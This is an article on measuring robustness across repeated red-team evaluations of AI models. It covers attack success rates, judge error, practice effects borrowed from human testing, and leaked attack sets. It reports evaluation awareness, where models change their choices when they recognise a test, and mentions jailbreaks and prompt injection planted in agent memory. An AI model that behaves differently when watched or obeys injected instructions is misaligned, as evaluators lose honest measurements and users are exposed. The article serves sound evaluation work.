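# Practice effects and item exposure in repeated red-team evaluations of AI models

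## Repeated red-team evaluations and the scores they compare

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points before a hostile party does. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency, defines the AI version as a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled setting and together with the developer. In a red-team evaluation, people or programs try to make a model break its safety rules, a judge decides whether each attempt succeeded, and the evaluator turns the verdicts into a score. In practice, people use the term "red teaming" more loosely. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, criticizes its use for every kind of AI testing, when it covers only one phase of testing.

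Developers and outside testers repeat red-team evaluations at each new release and compare the results. Attacks may succeed less often because the new model is more robust, but also because the developer has seen the attacks since the last test, the model has learned how such tests are usually built, or the testers have changed. Similarly, an exam candidate who has practised or seen the questions can get a better mark without knowing more of the subject. Educational and psychological testers have developed methods for dealing with this problem, but how far those methods apply to AI models is still partly an open question.

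A round is one complete evaluation of one model release. An item is one scored unit, which in red teaming is either a single attack prompt or a scenario in which testers may try whatever they like. The item bank is the full set of items, and a form is the set of items the evaluator uses in one round. Two rounds may use the same form, share some items, or share none. The tester is the person or program that produces the attacks, and the judge is the person or program that scores the responses.

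### Fixed attack sets and open-ended attack

In a fixed-set evaluation, every model receives the same prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index of this sort on 1 December 2026. The index combines four public evaluations with the company's own adversarial set, which tests whether refusals hold under common attack techniques, and it also gives credit for answering harmless requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measurement for AI, explains that a red-team evaluation needs such a check because a model that refuses anything sensitive will do well if only refusals are scored, and refusing sensitive requests has little to do with resisting attack.

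A fixed set of attacks is easy to rerun and keeps the items constant, but the attacks do not respond to the defence. In open-ended attack, testers read the model's answers and adjust. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models, draws on both methods in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It runs private benchmarks on new releases and gets fresh attacks from public contests. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on one such contest, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Every model failed at least some of the time. Programs can also act as testers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models.

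The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same model. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models with four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful goals. Attacks that disguised the request in some fixed way failed almost completely, while the strongest adaptive search succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the goals. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same gap in tests of defences. Attackers who adapted to each of 12 well-known defences had success rates above 90% against most of them. The speaker in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, who had a commercial interest because he or she was presenting Gray Swan's contest platform, says that static benchmarks give a "false sense of security". The two studies support that claim. However, no two rounds of open-ended attack contain the same attacks, so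 the evaluator can no longer say that both models were given the same test.

Evaluators repeat red-team tests because developers release new models often. New training can strengthen or undo a safeguard, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor. Gray Swan published five new model reports between 10 and 18 November 2026. Developers also compare their models' scores. In a June 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 between two of its earlier models on safety tests for coding and computer use. It also reported the lowest score yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

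### Attack success rate

Red-team evaluations usually report an attack success rate (ASR). According to *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025), this is typically the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards, though definitions vary between studies. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the name is misleading because published rates generally count attack goals rather than individual attempts. A goal is the harmful thing a tester wants from the model, and the tester may make many attempts at it.

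Suppose testers pursue ten goals and make ten attempts at each. They succeed six times on one goal, once on each of three others, and never on the remaining six. The attack success rate (ASR) is 9% per attempt, because nine of the hundred attempts worked, and 40% per goal, because testers achieved four of the ten goals at least once. The contest figures on Gray Swan's tracker show a similar gap. The 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts come to 2.8%, but 1,179 of the 4,508 testers, or 26%, achieved at least one break.

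The number of attempts allowed per goal therefore matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each independent attempt has a probability p = 0.02 of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten, 64% for fifty and 87% for a hundred. An evaluator who doubles the number of attempts allowed between rounds will report that the model is more vulnerable, even if the model has not changed.

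The rise depends on how p is spread over the goals as well as on its average. If each of ten goals has a 0.1 probability of success per attempt, the expected share of goals reached at least once is 10% with one attempt per goal and 88% with twenty. If attempts always succeed on one goal and never on the other nine, the share is 10% with either number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment on Llama 2, an older open model. As they changed the settings that control randomness in its output, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 over most of the range, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose because more goals now had a small chance of success.

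The choice of goals also affects the ASR. If a model complies with 2 of 20 harmful requests, its ASR is 10%. If the test adds five requests that are labelled harmful but that any sensible policy would allow, and the model answers them all, the ASR rises to 7 out of 25, or 28%. Chouldechova and colleagues found such requests in a widely cited set of 160 "harmful" prompts, including one that asked for tips on using dating apps. Of the set's ten prompts on political activity, they judged that one clearly violated the policy in question, seven were borderline and two were harmless.

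Then there is the judge. Let α be the true rate of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises (the true positive rate), and FPR the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes (the false positive rate). On average the measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true rate (α = 0.5) and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet one model scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. A true positive rate (TPR) of 0.76 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.16 would produce the first score, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 would produce the second. A judge can therefore be equally accurate on two equal models and still score them differently, if its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. When true rates are low, as they are today, false positives distort scores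 the most. For a model with a true rate of 2%, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of only 0.03 will report 4.7% on average, and more than half of that comes from false positives.

The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

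### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft make a general argument from these problems, starting with an example from medicine. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years and 40% of patients on the old one do, a doctor wants to know how future patients will fare. The two percentages only estimate the wider population's survival rates, which statisticians call estimands. It would be a mistake to compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-teaming researchers regularly make this kind of mistake.

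They define the quantity that an ASR estimates, its estimand, as the probability of success under a probabilistic threat model. The threat model has three parts: a criterion for what counts as undesirable behaviour, a distribution of goals from which the test goals are drawn, and the conditions of attack, such as the attackers' resources and information. They then propose two conditions that together suffice for a meaningful comparison of two ASRs. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the two estimands be worth comparing. *Measurement validity* requires that each ASR be a sound measurement of its estimand, which depends partly on the quality of the prompts and the judge. Confidence intervals don't help meet either condition, because they account for chance variation but not bias.

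The main case that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss is a published comparison of two attack methods on the same Llama 2 model, with success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The original researchers drew 392 responses per goal for the method with the higher rate and kept the most promising one, but drew only one response per goal for the other method. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues gave a smaller Llama 2 model the plain requests from another study fifty times each, with no attack method, and reached a success rate of 0.83. The best attack in that study had scored 0.88, under a different judge.

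In their earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) wrote more bluntly that success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". Read strictly, that would rule out nearly every published comparison between releases. The later paper is more useful to an evaluator because it replaces the near-prohibition with conditions that a careful team can try to meet. It also exempts red teaming that aims only to show that some failure is possible, because one success is enough to show that.

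Both conditions are harder to meet when scores are compared over time. An evaluator can make the two estimands nominally match by keeping the goals, the number of attempts and the judge the same. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a standard set-up still does not guarantee a fair comparison, since the judge may err differently on different models. Disclosing the items can also make a comparison unfair. Once a developer has trained a model on the test goals, those goals no longer represent the wider population of goals for that model, although they may still do so for every other model.

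### Two measurement models

The older of the two models that testing specialists use is classical test theory. It treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E.

A test-taker's true score is the average they would get over infinitely many independent repetitions of the test, and the errors in individual scores average out to zero. People remember the questions, so for them this is only a thought experiment, but an evaluator can come close to it with a model by running the same form of the test many times in fresh conversations while the model's weights stay fixed.

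"True" here means true for that form and that judge. Suppose 24 of 200 attacks succeed in the first round, an ASR of 12%, with the successes spread evenly over the form. The developer then sees half of the items and trains the next release to resist exactly those, changing nothing else. In the next round, 12 of 200 attacks succeed, or 6%, but the rate on the 100 items the developer never saw is still 12%. More repetitions will only confirm the 6%, because the exposure changed T but not E.

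Item response theory works at the level of the single item. Its two-parameter logistic model, which Stanford AIMS Lab applies to red teaming, gives the probability P that a model resists a given attack:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's robustness. The item's difficulty, b, is the strength of the attack, so few models withstand a difficult item. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply the item separates robust models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the model resists the attack half the time.

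For an item with a = 2 and b = 0.5 and a model with θ = 1, the exponent is −2 × 0.5 = −1, so P = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73 and the attack succeeds 27% of the time. If the next release has θ = 1.5, the exponent becomes −2, P rises to 0.88, and the attack succeeds 12% of the time. If the model instead stays at θ = 1 but faces a weaker attack with b = 0, the exponent is also −2 and the success rate is also 12%. Because θ and b enter the formula only through their difference, θ − b, a more robust model and an easier item can produce the same success rate, and the evaluator needs outside information to tell them apart. The size of the drop also depends on the item's discrimination, a. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, the same improvement from θ = 1 to θ = 1.5 would lower the success rate only from 44% to 38%.

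The formula also explains a complaint in OpenAI's July 2026 article that the company's latest models had already saturated the common robustness evaluations. When θ is far above every b in the form, P is close to 1 for both old and new models, so further gains in θ barely raise the score.

The assumption that a single θ covers all attacks may not hold. Adaptive attacks succeed where fixed ones fail, but this isn't evidence against the assumption, since adaptive attacks may simply be harder items. Better evidence would be models ranking in a different order on different kinds of attack. Anthropic's June results are weak evidence of this. Mythos 5 was in the middle of the field on some agent safety tests and at the top on Gray Swan's benchmark, though such small differences could also be noise. If there are several kinds of robustness, an evaluator has to keep the mix of attacks the same from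 round to round, or the average will change with the mix.

### What can move a score between rounds

If measured robustness is 1 minus the ASR, at least seven things can change it from one round to the next.

| Source of change | What differs in the later round | Effect on measured robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Real change in robustness | The model resists more, or fewer, of the whole stated population of attacks | Up or down, and rightly so |
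| Exposure of items | Somebody has used disclosed items to prepare the model | Up |
| Evaluation meta-knowledge | The model has learned how tests are typically built and acts differently when it meets one | Usually up; down if it treats a recognised test as harmless and complies |
| Tester skill | The testers have gained experience or better tools, or the experienced ones have left | Down with more skill, up with less |
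| Form difficulty | The new form contains stronger or weaker attacks | Down with stronger attacks, up with weaker |
| Judge change | The judge counts more, or fewer, responses as successes | Down if more, up if fewer |
| Sampling error | Chance has favoured other items or other responses | Either way |

In the logistic model, only the top row is a change in θ. A harder form raises b for every model that takes it, as does a more skilful tester in open-ended rounds. Exposure lowers b only for the prepared model, so a second model that has not been exposed to the items can serve as a check. A change of judge relabels the responses without changing θ or b. For example, according to *Gray Swan*, a third-party summary page, Gray Swan and Anthropic corrected the grading of a prompt-injection benchmark and updated the published numbers.

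Meta-knowledge is harder to classify because it could raise or lower scores. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs of test awareness shaping a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, and that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of which way this pushed the model's behaviour. Sampling error is easier to estimate. With 200 independent items and an ASR of 12%, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points.

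These effects can also cancel. Suppose a release raises θ from 1 to 1.5 while the testers, with a year's more experience, raise the typical b from 0.5 to 1. The difference θ − b is 0.5 in both rounds, so with a = 2 the attacks succeed 27% of the time in each. The published score stays the same, although last year's attacks would succeed only 12% of the time against the newer model.

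## Practice effects in human testing, and whether they carry over to models

People who take the same kind of test twice usually score higher the second time. Psychologists call this a retest effect or a practice effect. Scharfen, Blum and Holling (2018), in *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*, define it as the gain when the same people repeat a test or take another version of equal difficulty. Their definition includes gains from any cause. Comparing scores over time requires a narrower definition, in which a practice effect is a change in score that comes from earlier testing or preparation and not from a change in the broader trait the test is meant to measure.

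Scores can rise on a retest for several reasons. Candidates may remember particular questions. They may have found a better strategy, such as ruling out wrong options in a multiple-choice test instead of solving the problem. They may be more familiar with the format or less anxious. They may also have learned something that improved the ability being tested. Schleicher, Van Iddekinge and colleagues, in *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try Again*, also point to measurement error, which can move a second score up or down.

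Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019) explain in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects in Cognitive Ability* that these causes affect the accuracy of the second score differently. If the ability has grown, the higher score is correct. If the candidate has learned tricks that work only on this test, the second score measures the ability less well than the first. If nerves or an unfamiliar format held the candidate back the first time, the second score is the better measurement. We can't tell from the size of a gain which of these has happened.

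### How large the gains are

The widely cited *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) pooled 50 studies of cognitive ability tests, with 107 samples and 134,436 people. After adjustment for statistical error, scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations on average. According to Schleicher and colleagues, these results mean that an applicant at the 50th percentile on the first test would reach the 60th on the second and the 71st on the third. They also note that 84% of the studies took place in educational settings and that the median sample had only 91 people, so the average may not fit job applicants well.

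Gains from retesting usually level off. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) covered 122 studies and 153,185 people and found no further gain after the third test. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) found an average first gain of 0.28 standard deviations and further gains up to the fourth test. In the meta-analysis of mental speed tests, however, which covered 21,810 people, response times were still falling at the fourth test. Gains also did not level off across the three tests in a recent experiment with 203 people, *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Pallentin, Rummel and Danner, 2026). Scores rose by about two thirds of a standard deviation at each retest, more than twice the usual average.

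For red teaming, it matters more how much of the gain remains when the questions change. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, review the meta-analyses and give average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people repeat the identical form, and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take an alternate one. Somewhat more than half of the gain therefore carries over to new questions, though this estimate is rough because it compares averages across different studies. When the alternate form changes only the surface features of the same underlying problems, the gain is often almost as large as on the identical form. Rewording last year's items may therefore not remove the practice effect.

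Gains are larger after a short interval but remain noticeable after several years. People of higher ability may also gain more. Schleicher and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis that found gains of 0.17, 0.40 and 0.80 standard deviations for people of low, medium and high ability. Pallentin's experiment found no such difference, though with 203 people it could easily have missed a modest one.

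### Strategy refinement

Sommer and Arendasy favour the strategy refinement hypothesis. It holds that people know several ways to solve a given kind of problem, some better than others, and remember how well each has worked on which kind of task. Updating that memory takes mental effort. When someone has at least a 70% chance of solving a question, they have enough effort left over to notice which approach works, and they choose better next time, even with little or no feedback. Practice therefore improves a narrow skill at this type of test.

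The hypothesis explains much of the pattern. Identical forms share more design features with the first test than alternate forms do, so more of the refined strategy applies. Test-takers refine their strategy gradually, so scores can still rise on a third test. Able people find more of the questions easy and so have more chances to learn. Because the skill is narrow, the gains do not seem to spread to broader abilities such as general intelligence.

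Arendasy and Sommer (2017), in *Reducing the effect size of the retest effect*, tested the hypothesis experimentally. They randomly assigned 960 people to five conditions, which varied the form of the retest and how the computer chose the questions. Everyone took four ability tests twice, about a month apart. In some conditions the first session was adaptive, meaning that the computer picked each question to suit the person's level. An adaptive test usually gives people questions they have an even chance of solving, which leaves little spare effort for refining a strategy. As the hypothesis predicts, an adaptive first session substantially reduced the gain at retest. When the first session used a fixed form, the gain persisted even if the second session was adaptive or used an alternate form.

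The experiment is better evidence than most of the field has, because random assignment rules out the possibility that different kinds of people chose different tests. But the 2025 review and the experiment come from the same two researchers, so the case for strategy refinement depends heavily on their work.

Lower anxiety explains less of the practice effect. Jendryczko and colleagues gave people seven sessions of a pattern-completion test, with different questions each time. Scores rose until the fourth session, but anxiety distorted the results only in the first two. Three earlier studies by Sommer and Arendasy found no distortion from anxiety.

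### Deliberate preparation

Candidates also prepare between tests, and the effect on their scores depends on the kind of preparation. Sommer and Arendasy report that learning only the format has a negligible effect, practising on sample questions raises scores by 0.22 to 0.40 standard deviations, and coaching, which adds instruction and feedback from a teacher, raises them by 0.33 to 0.64.

Even large data sets on practice can mislead. In *Exploring AI-Enabled Test Practice, Affect, and Test Outcomes in Language Assessment*, Burstein, Cardwell and colleagues (2025) studied 25,969 first-time takers of the Duolingo English Test. Duolingo, which employs the researchers, offers free practice tests with questions from a separate pool. The average score on the real test was 108.5 for people who took no practice tests, 112.4 for those who took one, 112.3 for two or three, 111.1 for four to six,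 and 108.6 for seven or more.

The study cannot show that a little practice helps or that a lot of it hurts, because people decided for themselves how much to practise. Someone with good English may take one practice test to see the format, while someone who is struggling takes eight. Their groups' average scores would then differ even if practice had no effect. Burstein and colleagues say that their findings are not causal. To measure the effect, Duolingo would have to assign the number of practice tests at random. A comparison of AI developers would have the same problem, since a developer may rehearse a red-team test ten times because the early results were bad.

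### Practising a test and knowing its questions

Ordinary retesting and preparation seem to leave the structure of a test largely intact. In most of the studies that Sommer and Arendasy review, no question becomes unusually easy for practised candidates once their higher overall level is taken into account, and the test keeps its usual relation to other tests. When candidates learn the actual questions in advance, however, the disclosed questions become easier and separate strong candidates from weak ones less sharply. Answers to them also correlate with each other more than ability alone would explain. The resulting error in a candidate's score depends on how many disclosed questions the form contains and how much easier they have become.

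The logistic model can illustrate the difference between practice and seeing a question beforehand, with θ now standing for a candidate's ability and P for the chance of a correct answer. A candidate with θ = 0.5 faces two questions with a = 1, one at b = 0 and a harder one at b = 1. The chances of a correct answer are 62% and 38%, or 50% on average. If practice raises the candidate's skill at this test by 0.5, the chances become 73% and 50%, or 62% on average, and the gap in difficulty between the questions stays the same. If the candidate has instead seen the harder question beforehand, and this lowers its b to 0 for that person, both chances are 62%, so the average is the same as with practice. On a new question at b = 1, however, the practised candidate has a 50% chance and the candidate who saw the leaked question still has 38%.

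The contrast between practice and disclosure is a useful guide to the cause of a gain, but real data do not always fit it neatly, and a shift in item difficulty does not prove a leak. Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007) studied 941 candidates in a high-stakes selection test in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*. Retest scores reflected general ability less and memory more than first scores did, and they no longer predicted the outcome they were supposed to predict. In the seven-session experiment by Jendryczko and colleagues, the difficulty of supposedly matched questions also shifted between sessions.

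People do not always gain much from seeing a test question a second time. *Repeat Testing Effects on Credentialing Exams* (2015) compared people who had failed a professional exam and then took either the identical form or a parallel one, and found equal gains. On questions they had first got wrong, candidates picked the same wrong answer again 68% of the time. Tang and Schultz (2020), in *The Effect of Repeat Exposure to Simulation Based Items*, found a similar result among 26,407 people retaking a licensing exam, 16,133 of whom saw some of the same long practical problems again. When these candidates retook the exam in the next quarter, their estimated ability had risen by 0.25 on the repeated problems and 0.20 on new ones. After three quarters, the gains were 0.48 and 0.39. The repeated problems gave a small advantage at most, and it did not fade with time, as it would if it came from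 simple memory.

These candidates had seen the questions under exam conditions and had failed, and many evidently did not know which of their answers were wrong. Leaked questions that people can study at leisure can raise scores considerably. *Detecting Examinees With Pre-knowledge in Experimental Data Using Conditional Scaling of Response* (Toton and Maynes, 2019) recounts a case in which test-takers posted content from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. Average scores in several countries rose by 50 to 100 points on sections marked from 200 to 800. In the paper's own experiment, 93 students received no questions in advance, half the questions, or half the questions with the correct answers. Response times alone distinguished disclosed from undisclosed questions with 96% accuracy.

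A developer who receives the full record of a red-team round is more like the students with the answers than the candidates who failed. The record contains each attack, the model's response and the judge's verdict, and the developer can study it for months.

### What can practise in an AI evaluation

The idea of a practice effect applies to AI models only if the same test-taker is present in both rounds, it retains something from the earlier round, and what it retains raises its score by more than it raises the trait being measured. In red teaming, that trait is robustness to the whole stated population of attacks.

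Unlike a human test-taker, a model with frozen weights and no memory between conversations retains nothing from one round to the next. Using the model does not change its weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and every new conversation starts from the same state. Its true score on a fixed form therefore stays constant. If it does better in a second round with the same attacks and the same judge, the evaluator should suspect chance, or that the provider has changed the system without changing its name.

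There is a small exception within a single conversation. People improve even during one test. Fehringer (2023), in *Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking*, tracked the eye movements of 141 people as they solved series of equally difficult spatial problems. From the first problem to the last, they became more accurate and looked more at the parts that mattered. A language model receives the earlier turns of a conversation as part of its input, so an attack may fare differently when it comes fifth than when it comes first. The effect ends with the conversation, so the evaluator can avoid it by starting a new conversation for each item.

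When a new release is tested, the model differs from the one in the previous round, but the developer still has its staff, records and training data. It can retain the attacks and build what it has learned into the next release. The equivalent of a person retaking a test is therefore the developer together with its successive models. The causes of human practice gains have fairly clear counterparts in this case.

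| Cause of a gain in people | Counterpart in a developer and its models | What the better score means |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of questions | The developer trains on the old attacks or blocks them | It overstates robustness to other attacks |
| Better strategy | The developer tunes the model against the types of attack this evaluator favours | It overstates robustness outside those types |
| Familiarity with the format | Training teaches the model what a safety test looks like | It may mislead in either direction |
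| Less anxiety | None; the nearest case is correcting a faulty set-up, such as a first round run without the product's safety filter | The later score is the more accurate one |
| Real learning | The developer finds a general weakness and repairs it | It is correct |

The first two premises hold for almost any developer that sees its results, but the third is contested. Red teaming is meant to help developers fix problems, and a score that rises because they fixed them is not an artefact. Whether the score has risen more than robustness depends on how widely the fixes work beyond the tested attacks, which must be measured in each case.

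Some of the human findings also apply less well to models. The average gain of 0.26 standard deviations is measured relative to the spread of scores among people, so evaluators should not subtract it from a model's result. Human gains level off after a few tests, but a developer can keep adding training data, so there is no obvious reason to expect a plateau after the third round. A longer interval between tests reduces practice effects in people because they forget, but a developer's stored log stays complete. The adaptive first test probably does not transfer either, because it works by leaving the candidate no spare effort for learning during the test. A developer learns afterwards, with as much time as it likes, and mostly from the attacks that succeeded.

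### Three hard cases

A developer might leave the model's weights unchanged but add a filter, a separate program that screens requests before they reach the model, built from the attacks that worked in the last round. The score then improves even though the model has retained nothing. This is puzzling only until the evaluator specifies what is being tested. Users and attackers deal with the whole system, which now contains information from the earlier round.

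The size of the real improvement depends on how well the filter blocks attacks beyond those already tested. In a hypothetical case, 12% of attacks of every kind succeed before the patch. Afterwards, the rate is 2% for the old attacks, 3% for reworded versions, 8% for new attacks of the same types and still 12% for other types. If the stated population of attacks is split evenly between the familiar types and other types, the true rate has fallen from 12% to 10%, but rerunning the old test would show a fall from 12% to 2%. Testing with reworded attacks would reveal almost none of this overestimate, much as human practice gains persist when only the superficial details of a question change.

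Chance can also make a patch look more effective than it is. Suppose 200 attacks each have a 12% probability of success, and 24 of them succeed. The developer installs a filter that does nothing and reruns those 24. About three will succeed again, so the filter appears to have stopped 21 attacks. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The effect is weaker when some attacks nearly always work and others never do, but a developer can guard against it by running each attack many times before and after the patch.

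**A model with persistent memory.** Some AI agents keep notes from one session to the next. If an agent records that a user tried to extract something harmful on Monday, it may be more cautious with that user on Tuesday, although its weights have not changed. This is the closest parallel to a human candidate, because the model itself retains something from the earlier session. The gain may be limited to that user or that kind of request. The notes may also make the agent more vulnerable if an attacker has planted a hostile instruction in them.

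Unlike a person's memory, an agent's notes can be erased. An evaluator who wants to compare releases should start every run from the same stored notes, or from none. But if the agent will carry months of notes in real use, testing it with an empty memory is unrealistic. In that case, the evaluator can run the same attacks on copies of the agent with and without accumulated notes and report the difference in results as the effect of memory.

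Suppose a developer trains its next model on the attacks from the last round, paired with the responses the old model should have given. The new model benefits from that round even if it starts from newly initialised weights, because the developer trained it on the logs. A practice effect therefore doesn't require the weights to carry over. Keeping the weights doesn't guarantee a practice effect either, since a developer that never sees the logs could fine-tune the old model for unrelated purposes and pass on nothing from the test.

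This case resembles coaching more than retesting, because the model receives both the questions and instruction on how to answer them. In people, coaching produces some of the largest gains, but only in the narrow skills the coach has trained. The same may not hold for models. Training on many varied attacks might teach a model to recognise harmful requests in general, which would be real learning, or it might teach only the wording of those attacks.

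A developer can separate practice effects from gains in robustness by comparing two copies of the same model, which is impossible with human test-takers. Both copies get the same further training, except that one is also trained on the logs of earlier red-team tests. Testers who do not know which copy is which then attack both with the old items and with new ones from the stated population. The difference between the copies on the new items estimates how much robustness the logs added. If the difference on the old items is larger, the excess is a practice effect.

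## Reused and leaked attack sets

An outside evaluator can seldom train two copies of a developer's model to find out what the old logs contributed. Usually it knows only that the model scored better than last time on the same attacks, and has to work out why. An item is exposed when it is disclosed to anyone who could use it to prepare a model for a later round. An exposed item is compromised when its result no longer reflects robustness to attacks that were not exposed. Exposure doesn't always compromise an item, since a developer may hold a set of attacks for years without using it.

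### Four explanations for a better score

A developer can improve its score on an old attack set in four ways, which testers can tell apart only by trying other attacks. It can put the items in its training data, so that the model learns to refuse those prompts. It can tune a filter to the known attacks without changing the model. It can train several versions and release the one that scores best on the set, which favours versions that were lucky on those items. Or it can harden the model against attacks in general.

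| What the developer did | Old items | New items of the same kinds | Other kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the items | Large gain | Gain if the model learned something general | Usually little gain |
| Tuned a filter to the known attacks | Large gain | Depends on how broadly the filter matches | Little or no gain |
| Picked the version with the best score | Some gain | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |
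| Hardened the model in general | Gain | Gain | Gain |

A filter is the easiest of these to isolate, provided the developer lets testers switch it off. Otherwise, a paired test can help. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes one that gives a system each harmful request first in plain form and then as a jailbreak, a prompt rewritten to get past the safeguards. A filter keyed to the wording of known jailbreaks would improve only the jailbreak results, and could even make the system look safer on jailbreaks than on plain requests.

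### How attacks reach developers

Publication is the most obvious way attack sets are exposed. JailbreakBench, a widely used public benchmark, includes harmful requests and the answers that models gave under attack. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) counted 1,803 such answers in its open repository, from five attack methods and four models, all in plain text. Nobody can tell who has copied them, because the hosting site shows only a few signs of interest, such as bookmarks. A developer that gathers training data from the web could collect such files unintentionally.

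Makers of filters deliberately collect attacks. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists the training data for a prompt-injection detector, including public datasets and prompts based on research papers and security competitions. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) describe their own filter in *GuardNet*. For one version, they added jailbreaks collected from the internet and attacks from HackAPrompt, a public contest. Other researchers use some of the same collections as tests.

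Attack sets can also leak less visibly through query logs, because testers have to send their attacks to any model that runs on the developer's servers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a large red-teaming competition, says the organisers reached OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own interface and all others through a service that forwards requests to the model providers. A private set therefore stops being fully private the first time someone runs it on a hosted model, unless the provider has agreed not to keep or use the prompts.

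Competitions can also share attacks with developers openly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors of the 2025 event, and the organisers of a 2026 prompt-injection competition shared data with developers afterwards. An evaluator who reuses a form should therefore assume exposure unless there is good reason to think otherwise, although none of this proves that a developer trained on any particular attack.

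### Public prompts against new ones

If exposure matters, models should do worse on new prompts than on public ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on ten guardrail models, which are filters that classify requests as harmful or harmless. The test used 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, a drop of 57.2 points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but was mediocre on both sets.

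Part of this drop comes from the different mix of harmless and harmful prompts in the two sets. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless questions that a guardrail should let through, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a lenient model does well on the public set even if it catches few attacks. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B passed 97% of the harmless prompts but caught only 22% of the harmful ones, and its accuracy dropped by 26 points between the sets. If we assume that each model handled the harmless prompts equally well in both sets, we can use Young's totals to estimate the results for harmful prompts alone. By this estimate, LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about 22% of the public attacks and 19% of the new ones, so nearly all of its drop disappears. Qwen3Guard caught about 91% and 30%, so a large drop remains.

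Even if the drop is real, exposure may not have caused it, because the new prompts also differed in kind. Most of them put a harmful request in a plausible professional setting, such as a research project or a security review, whereas the JailbreakBench prompts are direct requests for harmful content. Across all ten models, the error rate was 9% to 28% on the JailbreakBench categories and 97% on the new prompts with a business setting. Publication alone doesn't make prompts easy either, since the models got more than half of the prompts wrong in two public collections of jailbreaks. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to work, and acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination.

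Comparing the models helps a little more, because they were all tested on the same two sets. By the same calculation, IBM's larger Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught about 83% of the public attacks and 44% of the new ones. That 39-point drop may be mostly because the new attacks are harder. Qwen3Guard dropped by 61 points, and the extra 22 points suggest that its training fitted it more closely to prompts like the public ones. Even so, Alibaba may have trained it only on similar material, not on the test items themselves.

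The comparison by Neves and colleagues looks more dramatic. They tested Protect AI's detector on 50 prompts that a language model had written for them and on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They measured its performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught). F1 fell from 1.000 on the first set to 0.000 on the second, so the detector caught none of the harmful JailbreakBench prompts. Neves and colleagues treat this as evidence that it had memorised its training data.

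A simpler explanation is that the test used the wrong kind of prompt for the detector. Protect AI built it to find injected instructions and warns that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks", while the JailbreakBench prompts are plain harmful requests with nothing injected. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested the same detector on two other collections of plain harmful requests and also got a detection rate of zero. However, it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks, more than Protect AI's warning would suggest. Protect AI also reports 95% accuracy on 20,000 prompts from datasets that the detector had not trained on, against 99.9% on its own evaluation data, so the detector cannot have only memorised its training prompts.

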